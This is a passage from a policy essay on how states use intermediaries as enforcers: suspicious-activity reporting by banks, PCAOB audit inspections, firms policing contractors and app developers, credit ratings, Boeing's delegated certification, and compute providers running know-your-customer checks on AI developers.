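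FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks seemed to think they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Regulators called this defensive filing. It closely matches the behaviour in the model and is probably better evidence than the national totals, which could have other explanations. For example, prosecutors' priorities may have changed after September 2001, and a report can help convict somebody of fraud or drug dealing without appearing in the laundering statistics. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and presents his policy ideas as suggestions for debate.

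Large fines have not ended neglect. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, the largest penalty it has imposed on a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster. The broker-dealer had paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. Some institutions may be filing too many reports while others file too few, since each responds to its own estimate of the chance of being caught.

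The model may also overstate the harm from extra reports. It treats a report as a prompt to investigate one transfer, but FinCEN can also search all its reports for patterns. FinCEN's September 2026 analysis of investment scams run from overseas drew on 33,904 filings and identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. A report too weak to justify an investigation by itself might still be useful in such a search.

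### Two findings from Italy

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tests whether pressure from regulators makes reports worse. It examines on-site inspections of Italian banks in 2012 and 2013 by the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit, which receives suspicion reports as FinCEN does. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at uninspected banks over the same period. This should remove the effect of anything that affected all banks alike, such as a recession or a new law.

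Banks filed more reports after they were inspected. The additional reports included high-quality ones as well as weak ones, so the extra volume did not reduce the information the authorities received. The increase occurred mainly when the authorities followed the inspection with some action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. An inspection alone seems to have had much less effect.

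This doesn't refute Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point. The inspected banks may have been below that point, since inspectors do not choose banks at random and may have picked those that reported too little. The four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, the two bodies whose inspections they were evaluating.

But when Italian inspectors find a suspicious transfer that the bank did not report, they ask the bank to explain why, and propose a penalty only if its reasons are inadequate. Takáts assumed that this kind of judgment was impossible. A bank that expects a fair hearing about what it knew has less need to protect itself by reporting every transfer. Gara and colleagues describe a model by Lucia Dalla Pellegrina and Donato Masciandaro that adds a supervisor able to judge the bank's effort, which lowers the best fine.

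Those two economists later reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022). The paper covers 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to use their own judgement of risk instead of applying standard criteria. The change was supposed to reduce false alarms, but they probably increased. Bankers seemed to sacrifice accuracy to deter launderers. The economists also concluded that banks missed fewer criminal transfers, but they inferred this from a theoretical model and did not observe it.

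The two findings can both be true, because one describes reporting across the country after a rule change and the other compares inspected banks with uninspected ones. Italian banks in general may have been reporting too freely while the laggards among them started filing more useful reports after being inspected.

### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands and the United States also moved from fixed criteria to the bank's own judgement of risk. Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden compared the results in a 2009 study that both Italian papers discuss. Dutch banks filed fewer and better reports, while American banks filed more and the quality of the information declined.

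Unger and van Waarden linked the difference to how the authorities treat banks. Dutch supervisors relied largely on teaching banks how to comply, while American supervisors preferred harsh sanctions. That fits Takáts's argument about fines, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. Dutch banks may also have cooperated because they dealt with the same few officials year after year, an arrangement that a country with thousands of banks could not easily copy.

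Banks seldom find out which of their reports were useful, so they have trouble learning what to look for. Guidance would help with this problem, which a fee or a fine cannot solve. Gara and colleagues cite research from Malaysia in which awareness programmes, or simply evidence that the reporting system worked, improved compliance.

### De-risking

In Takáts's model, the bank can only report a customer or stay silent, but a real bank can also close the account. De-risking is the practice of dropping whole groups of customers because they look risky, without judging each one individually. It typically affects customers such as money-transfer shops and charities that work in war zones.

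Suppose a charity brings a bank $300 a year in profit before reporting costs and sends 30 payments abroad each year, all suspicious enough to report. If each report costs $20, the bank spends $600 a year on reports and loses money on the account, even if it is certain that the charity is honest. It will probably close the account. Takáts's remedy for too many reports, a fee per report, could leave more lawful customers without a bank. A $20 fee would double the bank's annual reporting cost for the charity to $1,200.

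Closing accounts is also a crude way to exclude criminals. If the bank in the earlier example refused every transfer with a high signal, it would turn away 11 lawful transfers for each criminal one. Hamdani's objection to gatekeeper liability applies here too, because honest customers suffer from the suspicion that dishonest ones create. Launderers may cope better, since they can move to businesses with weaker checks. Non-bank money transmitters have similar duties, but Judge and Kashyap cite reports that the Internal Revenue Service supervises them poorly.

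Researchers have described the effects of de-risking more than they have measured its scale. George Pavlidis, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that banks and regulators often go too far by ending relationships with higher-risk clients and placing heavy demands on nonprofit organisations. But banks have little reason to publicise such closures, and the figures may not distinguish customers dropped over laundering risk from those dropped for being unprofitable. American officials evidently think the problem is common enough to matter, although their actions don't show how many people it affects. A 2020 law requires regulators to consider the goal of bringing more people into the banking system, and agencies that proposed new rules in April 2026 expected fewer low-risk customers to lose access because of false alarms.

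### Do the controls stop much crime?

The best-known estimate of what money-laundering controls achieve comes from *Anti-money laundering* (2020). In it, the policy researcher Ronald Pol concluded that the controls affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered.

Pol acknowledges that the underlying data are poor. Nobody can observe criminal income directly, and researchers estimate it using different definitions and methods. The United Nations puts the amount laundered each year at between $800 billion and $2 trillion. But even if criminals handled only a fifth as much money as Pol assumed, the share would rise only from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

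A bigger problem is that money recovered is a poor measure of what the controls achieve. It leaves out crimes that people did not commit because the proceeds would have been hard to use, and the trouble that criminals go to when they launder money. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5 to 15 percent of the money they handle. If the controls account for even a tenth of that charge, they cost criminals 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the money, several times Pol's figure.

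That is only a possibility, though. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, two other critics whose work The Regulatory Review describes, say there is no evidence that laundering has declined or become harder. They object that official assessments mostly count the system's output, such as suspicion reports. If defensive reporting is common, the number of reports could rise while the system gets worse.

Judge and Kashyap think the controls are clearly better than none, but see several signs that they fall far short of what is possible. This seems about right. Pol's estimate is good evidence that the authorities recover very little, but weak evidence about how much laundering there would be if banks stopped looking for it.

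### The American reform proposal

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to punish banks less for isolated mistakes. Its *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026) separates the design of a bank's controls from their operation. A properly designed programme would have four parts: internal controls based on an assessment of risk, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States, and staff training. FinCEN generally would not act against a bank with such a programme unless there was a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. A federal banking supervisor planning serious action would normally have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice.

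This is close to what Takáts recommended. A bank that ran its programme properly but missed one criminal transfer would have less to fear, and so less reason to report everything. The director would also consider whether a bank had given investigators highly useful information, which would modestly reward quality. But the proposal sets no fee or penalty for a useless report, so a nervous compliance officer would still be safer filing one.

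The proposal also carries the opposite risk. TD Bank's controls looked adequate on paper for years, and a regulator would need to look closely at how a programme worked in practice to recognise a systemic failure. FinCEN wants independent testers to use objective criteria and not to replace the bank's judgement with their own. That would protect a careful bank from a fussy tester, but it might make it harder for a tester to challenge a bank that chose to rate its risks as very low.

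No final version of the proposal had appeared by early December 2026. The comment period ended on 9 June, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, issued a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster still described these as proposed rules in late October. If FinCEN adopts the rule as written, it will take effect 12 months after the agency issues it, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026).

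Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was also considering higher reporting thresholds and might take account of how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A higher cash threshold would cut routine filings without requiring anyone to judge which suspicions are worth reporting.

FinCEN has also reduced what the government itself collects. Since August, American companies have been permanently exempt from reporting their owners to FinCEN, so investigators will depend more on what banks find out. A further proposal, issued on 17 November and open for comment until 19 January 2027, would let banks stop collecting the same ownership details each time a company opens another account. It would also confirm that banks may ask a company's owners about their immigration status and right to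 work if other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that Congress, state authorities or a future administration may scrutinise a bank's reasons for asking. A bank that fears criticism whether or not it asks could turn the customer down instead.

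## What state backing changes

Banks look for money laundering because the law requires them to and a regulator can fine them if they don't. Most of the other intermediaries described so far also had some backing in public law. Gujarat's auditors needed a certificate from the state, European law required PIP to use a certifier, and American financial rules made credit ratings hard to avoid. Many were still lenient. State backing covers several legal tools, and a tool that gives an intermediary more power may not make it stricter.

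### Six forms of backing

In the willingness test, an intermediary's expected loss from being lax is q(L + R), where q is the chance of discovery, L is the penalty and R is the lost reputation. Some forms of state backing raise that loss, while others give the intermediary more leverage by leaving the target fewer alternatives.

| Form of backing | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to use an intermediary | The target cannot go without | The target may still find a lenient rival |
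| Licence that the state can withdraw | Raises L and excludes unlicensed rivals | Has little effect if the state never withdraws one |
| Inspection of the intermediary's work | Raises q | Has little effect if nothing follows a bad result |
| Liability | Raises L | Raises fees and encourages defensive reporting |
| Immunity | Makes strictness cheaper if it covers refusals and reports | Lowers L if it covers lenient verdicts |
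| Legal force for verdicts | The target loses more without approval | Leniency becomes more valuable, and R falls |

A mandate gives an intermediary leverage but no reason to use it. *The New Gatekeepers* uses stock exchanges to illustrate the leverage. In the early 1900s the New York Stock Exchange handled only a fraction of the trades even in New York, so a broker it excluded could still trade in offices and coffee houses or on the street. Federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983.

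An intermediary that loses its licence loses all of its future business. The lax auditor in the earlier example had a 5 percent chance of being caught, and being strict would have cost it $2 million more than being lax. If its licence were worth $200 million in future profit and the state always withdrew the licence from an auditor it caught, the expected cost of being lax would rise by $10 million. If the state withdrew the licence in only one case out of ten, that cost would rise by only $1 million, and the auditor would still do better by being lax.

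Legal immunity can make intermediaries stricter or more lenient, depending on which decisions it protects. Customers cannot sue an American bank for reporting them as suspicious, so the bank has less reason to hold back a report. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs immunity for wrong approvals, which would reduce their incentive to be strict. The 1996 statute that superseded the Prodigy ruling gives online services both kinds of immunity. They don't risk damages when they remove posts in good faith or, in most cases, when they leave unlawful posts up.

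An intermediary's verdict has legal force when the law attaches automatic consequences to it. For example, a bank is allowed to hold less capital against a highly rated bond. The bond's issuer then has more to gain from a lenient rating, and the rating agency keeps its customers even if few people trust its ratings.

### Public inspection of company auditors

The best evidence on inspection comes from the audits of American listed companies. Until the early 2000s, audit firms reviewed one another in a scheme the profession paid for, and even a large firm was reviewed only once every three years. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the reform mainly raised q and added some penalties, whereas the Gujarat trial also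 took away the client's choice of auditor.

PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits and examine the firm's quality controls. The firm must correct the faults they find and change how it does later audits. If it addresses criticisms of its quality controls within 12 months, the board keeps them confidential. Otherwise, the board publishes them. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* (2026) says the prospect of an inspection gives audit teams an incentive to work well, and the chance to keep criticism private gives the firm another. The four largest firms all received criticisms of their quality controls in their first round of inspections.

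In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections began. If they did, share prices should have moved more when a company reported earnings above or below expectations. The researchers measured the price change over the three days around each announcement and related it to the gap between reported earnings and analysts' median forecast.

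The board phased in its inspections, which gave the researchers comparison groups. In 2003 it carried out limited inspections of the four largest audit firms, and in 2004 it began annual full inspections of every firm with more than 100 listed clients. It spread the first inspections of smaller American firms over three years. For the large firms, the researchers compared American clients with foreign companies listed in the United States whose foreign auditors the board was not yet inspecting. For the small firms, they compared companies whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors had not yet been inspected.

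After inspections of the large audit firms, their clients' share prices responded almost 20 percent more strongly to the same surprise in earnings. This increase is about as large as the drop in response after a major blow to the credibility of accounts. The response also showed a significant increase among the small firms' clients. Few of those clients became subject to other parts of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act at the same time, so the rest of the law probably doesn't explain their increase.

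The result describes what investors believed, and investors can be wrong. It covers the whole new regime, so it cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of penalties or new auditing standards. Gipper and colleagues did not compare the benefits with the costs. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

Some governments refused to let American inspectors examine local auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares these auditors with foreign auditors who were open to inspection. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before the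 inspection regime, which makes it less likely that national differences explain the gap. The benefit appeared even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

Inspections may also help companies that the inspectors have no power over. Shroff's *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* studied non-American companies that were not subject to American regulation but whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected. It reports that these companies raised extra outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. The effects were larger where no local regulator carried out inspections.

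Fear of an inspector could make auditors too harsh, as fear of fines makes banks report too much. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at audits of companies' internal controls. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) finds that when inspectors then found more deficiencies, auditors gave more clients an adverse opinion. At least some of this extra severity was overdue, because before 2010 auditors had increasingly been giving clean opinions to companies whose accounts were materially wrong. Some auditors, however, say that the deficiencies inspectors find are mostly differences of professional judgement.

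*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the evidence favours inspection on balance, though it acknowledges that the model has strong critics. That conclusion seems reasonable, because studies using several research designs support it. They also agree with the findings on Italian banks, whose reporting improved mainly when the authorities followed an inspection with some action.

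### Which audits the inspectors choose

A check raises q only for work that might be inspected. Large audit firms also inspect their own teams, and Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams can often predict which audits the firm will choose. They put more effort into those audits, which makes a good rating more likely. The rating then overstates the quality of the uninspected audits.

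The PCAOB has begun to reconsider how it inspects audit firms. In 2025 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets* (2026). Its chairman, Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality-control system and use individual audits mainly to confirm how that system works. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (2026), he argued that the current sample of audits is not statistical and gives an incomplete picture of the firm. He gave the example of Arthur Andersen, where people sometimes knew the right accounting answer but the firm had no reliable way to make that answer prevail over a partner's interest in the client.

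The argument has some force, but a partner who wants to please a client cares about the chance that an inspector will open that client's file. If inspectors open fewer files, q falls for that partner, however good the firm's manual is. In the *Confidence in the Capital Markets* speech, a board member said he would hesitate to abandon the present approach entirely, because reviews of individual audits may have done the most to improve quality. Logothetis says inspectors will keep reviewing files, choose them less predictably and may sometimes review more of them. That could work better than the current method, depending on how many files they open.

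In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Two months later, Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported better inspection results for the six largest firms. Those results could come from better audits or more lenient inspectors, and an outsider can't tell which from a headline count of faults.

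### Companies ordered to police others

American regulators have also ordered large companies, which Van Loo calls enforcer-firms, to supervise the businesses they deal with. These companies have plenty of leverage, but the state has to make them willing to use it.

In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects bank customers, brought its first enforcement action, against Capital One, a credit card company. Staff at a call centre it had hired told some cardholders that extra products were free or implied that they were compulsory. Customers paid about $140 million for the products over two years. The CFPB found nothing wrong with the script Capital One had supplied, but blamed the company for failing to notice that staff were ignoring it. Capital One paid a $25 million penalty and had to audit its contractors on site and keep the right to end their contracts. The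 CFPB barred it from recovering the penalty from anyone else, so L stayed with the company that was supposed to do the checking.

Citibank went further and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. But its reviewers made the same mistake as the audit firms with predictable inspections. The telemarketers knew which calls the reviewers would hear and used a misleading script on the others. The CFPB fined Citibank $35 million in 2015.

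After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP paid close to $20 billion in regulatory actions, while Transocean, the contractor that owned the drilling platform, paid $1.4 billion. BP's settlement also required it to audit its contractors under its board's supervision. *The New Gatekeepers* traces this allocation to the idea that those who profit most from an activity should bear most of the cost of keeping it clean, and those who profit most can also afford more monitoring.

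Regulators save money by having large companies enforce rules on contractors. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, while the CFPB had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large institutions. An agency already supervises the large company, so it doesn't have to learn about a new profession of auditors. The company also usually knows more about its contractors than an official would.

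A firm that enforces rules on its suppliers can do little except stop buying from them. A contractor with many other customers may not mind, and those customers may each assume that somebody else is checking. A small supplier may also hide records from a customer that could become a competitor, as many of Amazon's suppliers have reason to fear, but it could safely show the same records to an inspector. Firms may also monitor only for show. In one case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a company's representative explained privately that it had sent a telemarketer written reprimands "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

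The legal scholar Kristin Hickman, reviewing Van Loo's article for Jotwell in 2020, observed that there was little evidence on when enforcer-firms work. Van Loo says much the same. For government enforcement, however, he cites a study that measured a modest effect, with more frequent inspections cutting factory pollution by about 3 percent.

### Why Apple complied and Facebook didn't

Bendix and MacKay, in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2022), supply some of the missing evidence. They followed Apple and Facebook from 2010 to 2020, while the FTC was pressing both companies to police app developers on their platforms. Both resisted at first. Apple eventually complied, but Facebook kept failing to do so.

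Apple took 30 percent of what developers earned through its store. Some developers made free games in which children could buy things without realising they were spending money. After a parent typed in a password, the child could buy without limit for 15 minutes, and one child spent $2,600 in a game called Pet Tap Hotel. Parents complained, newspapers and television programmes covered the story, and customers sued. The FTC told app stores in early 2012 to do more. Within ten months, the share of children's games on Apple's platform that sold extras had risen from 11 to 30 percent.

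In 2013 Apple settled the lawsuit and began explaining the charges, and in early 2014 it added a clear warning about the 15-minute period. The FTC then made it pay customers $32.5 million and issued a 20-year order. Apple later made it easy for parents to block such purchases altogether, and it avoided further investigations.

In 2009 Facebook secretly changed its settings so that an app could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. An FTC order made Facebook responsible for verifying how outside developers protected the data. Facebook added a disclosure about friends' data to its privacy policy but removed it within months, while the collection continued. In 2015 it let dozens of developers keep their access without vetting them. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an email that he could not think of a case in which leaked data had "caused a real issue for us". The FTC also required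 Facebook to have an outside auditor, but *The New Gatekeepers* notes that the auditor's 2018 report described the company's demands on developers by citing its published policies.

Cambridge Analytica used a personality test taken by 270,000 people to gather data on about 87 million of their friends. A little-noticed 2015 article described the firm's activities, but Facebook did nothing until March 2018, when major newspapers published insiders' accounts and Facebook's share price fell 8 percent.

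Bendix and MacKay attribute the difference to the presence of an alarm. Parents could see the charges on a bill, so Apple could expect every lapse to lead to complaints, then press coverage, then an investigation. Facebook's users, however, couldn't see where their data went. In the willingness test, q was high for Apple and low for Facebook, although the same agency supervised both under similar orders.

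The comparison covers only two companies, and they differed in other ways. Apple could stop the worst games without much damage to its business, while Facebook's access to data attracted the developers who made its network more useful, so strictness probably hurt Facebook more. Bendix and MacKay reply that both companies resisted at first, so their business models cannot explain the outcome. But their early resistance shows only that neither wanted to police developers while being lax had few consequences. The alarm still seems to explain the timing better, since each company changed when the publicity became intense.

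In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 23 percent of its previous year's profit, and required regular independent privacy audits with public results. The audits were supposed to substitute for complaints that users could not make. As Bendix and MacKay point out, the FTC responded to an unreliable intermediary by adding another one.

### Ratings that the law required

An intermediary can become impossible to dismiss when its judgments have legal force. Kruck counts at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws that used credit ratings by 2004. These rules used ratings to determine, for example, which bonds a fund could hold and how much capital an insurer needed. Only ratings from government-recognised agencies counted, which helped keep competitors out.

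After those agencies badly misjudged mortgage products, Congress tried to take the power back. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required every federal regulator to replace ratings in its rules with another standard within a year. By the end of 2016, regulators had put fewer than half of the act's requirements on ratings into effect.

Regulators had trouble finding a substitute for the rating agencies. A rule that treats all assets alike encourages banks to buy the riskiest ones, so regulators needed a measure of risk. The Federal Reserve said supervisors generally lacked the resources to rate individual assets regularly across hundreds of institutions. After decades of using other people's ratings, they had never developed the capacity to produce their own. Where regulators did replace the agencies, they often let banks, the targets of the rules, assess themselves using internal ratings.

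Kruck doubts that removing every reference to ratings from regulation would have weakened the agencies much. Investors used the big agencies' ratings because other investors did, and years of official use had strengthened the habit. Moody's revenue nearly doubled, from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. That is consistent with Kruck's view but doesn't prove it, because regulators had left many of the references in place and the growth may have come from companies issuing more bonds.

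According to Kruck, an intermediary becomes harder to remove if it was powerful to begin with, if the state gives it a large role, and if the arrangement lasts a long time. Regulators want the most capable intermediary, but that is also the one they will find hardest to discipline later. Even strict supervision can help entrench it, because investors may take the supervision as a sign that the intermediary is now trustworthy.

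### Boeing's own inspectors

With aircraft, the American government went further and let manufacturers' employees act on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new design before airlines can fly it. The agency delegates much of this work to engineers on the manufacturer's payroll, who are supposed to represent the FAA when they check their company's aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing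 employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

The Boeing engineers risked their careers if they offended their employer, whereas an outside auditor who offends a client loses one contract. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA had a few dozen staff to supervise about 1,500 Boeing employees in the programme, so it had little chance of noticing what they left out. The certificate had full legal force, and no airline or passenger could reasonably have questioned it.

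Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing also withheld information that a government engineer might also have missed. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over who represents it and forbade managers to interfere with those representatives. In 2019, the agency had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it did not let the company resume part of that work until September 2025. The FAA could take over the work because it still had inspectors who knew how to check an aircraft, whereas the financial regulators had nobody who could take over from Moody's.

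### Pressure without a law

Officials can also get an intermediary to act without giving it a legal duty. In *Chokepoints* (2016), Natasha Tusikov examined non-binding agreements that internet and payment companies made with the owners of famous brands under pressure from American, British and European officials. Companies such as Google, PayPal and Visa agreed to withdraw services from sellers of counterfeit goods. They relied on their terms of service, which allowed them to drop a customer without a court order, and a seller who had done nothing wrong had few ways to appeal.

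Counterfeiting is illegal, but payment companies have also cut off a group that no court had found to have broken the law. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing American diplomatic cables. Politicians and officials had condemned the group.

On the willingness test, officials who apply informal pressure raise the expected penalty for keeping a customer without defining what the customer has done wrong. The intermediary can't show that it checked carefully, because nobody has told it what to check, so closing the account is usually the safest response. Officials can then attribute the decision to a private company, which can say it was protecting its business.

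The US Supreme Court considered such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. According to the NRA, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Some of the NRA's insurance programmes did break New York law, so the insurers had good reason to fear her.

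The court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. Officials may criticise a group and punish genuine violations, but they may not coerce a company into punishing the group for its views. Because the case had not gone to trial, the justices assumed that the NRA's account was true. A lower court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The unanimous ruling limits officials' use of regulated companies against somebody's speech, so it would not help a seller whom PayPal wrongly took for a counterfeiter.

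A published duty that required reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal would deal with more of these cases. The government could also be sued if the duty was unlawful, which may be why officials sometimes prefer to ask informally by phone.

### Could the state do the job itself?

Inspection seems to be the most useful form of state backing. But Weil's objection to licensing AI auditors applies here too, since a state able to catch a bad verifier could perhaps check the firms it verifies itself. Bendix and MacKay make a similar point about enforcer-firms, that monitoring an agent closely defeats the purpose of delegating. In 2019 the FTC had 1,100 staff and a $311 million budget for consumer protection across the whole economy.

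The usual reply is that checking some of a verifier's work costs much less than doing all of it. The PCAOB reviewed only parts of the 880 audits it inspected. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking over all the work the agency delegates would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

How much the state must check depends on the other terms of the willingness test. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that strictness costs an auditor $0.5 million in checking and an expected $4 million in lost business. Suppose also that only a government recheck can expose a lax audit, and that a recheck does so 60 percent of the time. The auditor will be strict if the government rechecks more than the following share of audits.

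| What the auditor loses if caught | Client can leave | Client cannot leave |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 15% | 2% |
| $10 million | 75% | 8% |
| $6 million | Even 100% is too little | 14% |

The reply to Weil is sound when the penalty is large, because rechecking 15 percent of the audits is much cheaper than doing them all. If the penalty is $10 million and clients can switch auditors, the government would have to repeat three audits in four and might as well do the work itself. If it assigns auditors to clients, it has to repeat only one in twelve. A government that wants to spend little on inspection therefore has a strong reason not to let clients choose their auditors.

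The reply also fails when the number of targets is small. Much of the cost of inspection is hiring people who understand the subject and giving them the right tools, and the state must pay that whether it checks five cases or fifty. Sampling also doesn't help much if a single mistake could be disastrous, because it makes auditors careful on average but leaves the government dependent on the audits that nobody rechecked. It would be safer for the government to check every one of the riskiest decisions, as the FAA did when it took back the job of issuing final certificates for the 737 MAX.

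Finally, the state must be able to manage without an intermediary that fails. Where few firms can do the work, as may happen with IVOs, the threat to withdraw a licence is weak. A regulator could depend less on these firms by doing a few complete audits itself each year, even where a private firm would be cheaper. This would keep its staff competent to judge other people's audits and able to take over some of the work if the regulator had to withdraw a licence.

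## Compute providers as enforcers

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Few developers can afford to build a data centre on that scale, so many rent from a compute provider, which can cut off their access at any time. Heim and colleagues argue that this makes the provider a natural intermediary. Chips are physical objects that somebody can find, count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace.

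The cloud market is also concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 29 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Those figures include ordinary websites and storage, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave have also won very large AI contracts. Still, a regulator would have far fewer firms to supervise than bank regulators do.

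Renting out computing power allows finer control than selling chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a government cannot recall a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it. A compute provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and can reduce or cut off that customer's access.

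### Four roles

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Providers could do much of this without reading a customer's code or data.

| Role | What the provider can do already | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guard buildings, update hardware, run firewalls | Whether the customer's staff are careless with a model's files |
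| Keeping records | Store names, payment details, chip types and hours of use | Who is really behind a false or borrowed identity |
| Verifying activity | Estimate how much computation a customer used, and whether it looks like training | What data went into a model, or what the model can do |
| Enforcing rules | Close an account or reduce its capacity | Which models a customer is running, so it cannot block just one |

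Security is the role that providers have most reason to perform well, because customers will pay for it. Heim and colleagues think that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A stolen model could harm people who do business with neither company, so the market will probably supply too little protection and the government may have to set a higher standard.

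Record keeping is easy too, since providers need most of the information for billing. Customers can lie about their name or location, but they can hardly falsify the number of chips they rented. The records would be especially useful after an accident or attack, when investigators want to know who trained the model responsible.

### What chip-hours and traffic reveal

The bill alone sets a ceiling on how much computation a customer could have done. If the customer has N chips, each capable of s operations a second, and runs them at a fraction u of full speed for t seconds, the total is

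C = N × s × u × t

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 60 days. At full speed they would perform about 10²⁶ operations. If the developer gets 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵, roughly twice the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The provider can estimate that percentage more accurately from the chips' power consumption.

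It is harder to tell what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to be recognisable because thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular patterns, but send little to the internet. A model answering users' questions would have more outside traffic. Many providers already measure chip activity and network traffic to improve their services.

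In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model was running. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Real customers could disguise a training run, although doing so would probably slow their computing. Heim and colleagues also worry that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent company to the government.

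False alarms seem manageable for compute providers. If a provider has 200 customers with very large clusters and its software wrongly flags 5 percent of them, it can phone all ten companies, whereas a bank with a million transfers cannot phone every customer it wrongly flags.

None of these measurements shows whether a model is safe. A developer could train one model with careful safeguards and another to help people build weapons, and both runs could use the same power and produce the same traffic.

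### The know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim proposed checks based on those that banks carry out, but only for customers using a great deal of computing power. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They expected the computing power used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, a leading model in 2026 would need 8 to 64 times as much, so the original threshold would now cover many more developers unless the government raised it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers get the same result with less computing power.

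A provider would verify the identity of the company, its directors and its owners before the customer reached the threshold. It would also ask what the computing power was for and watch for signs that the answer was untrue. Customers sometimes buy more capacity over time, so Egan and Heim recommend warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. A provider would usually know much earlier that a customer was going to reach it, since customers spending tens of millions of dollars normally negotiate with the sales team.

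The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include being on a sanctions list, having unexplained funding or requesting far more computing power than today's leading models need. The government could also forbid providers from serving particular companies without a licence.

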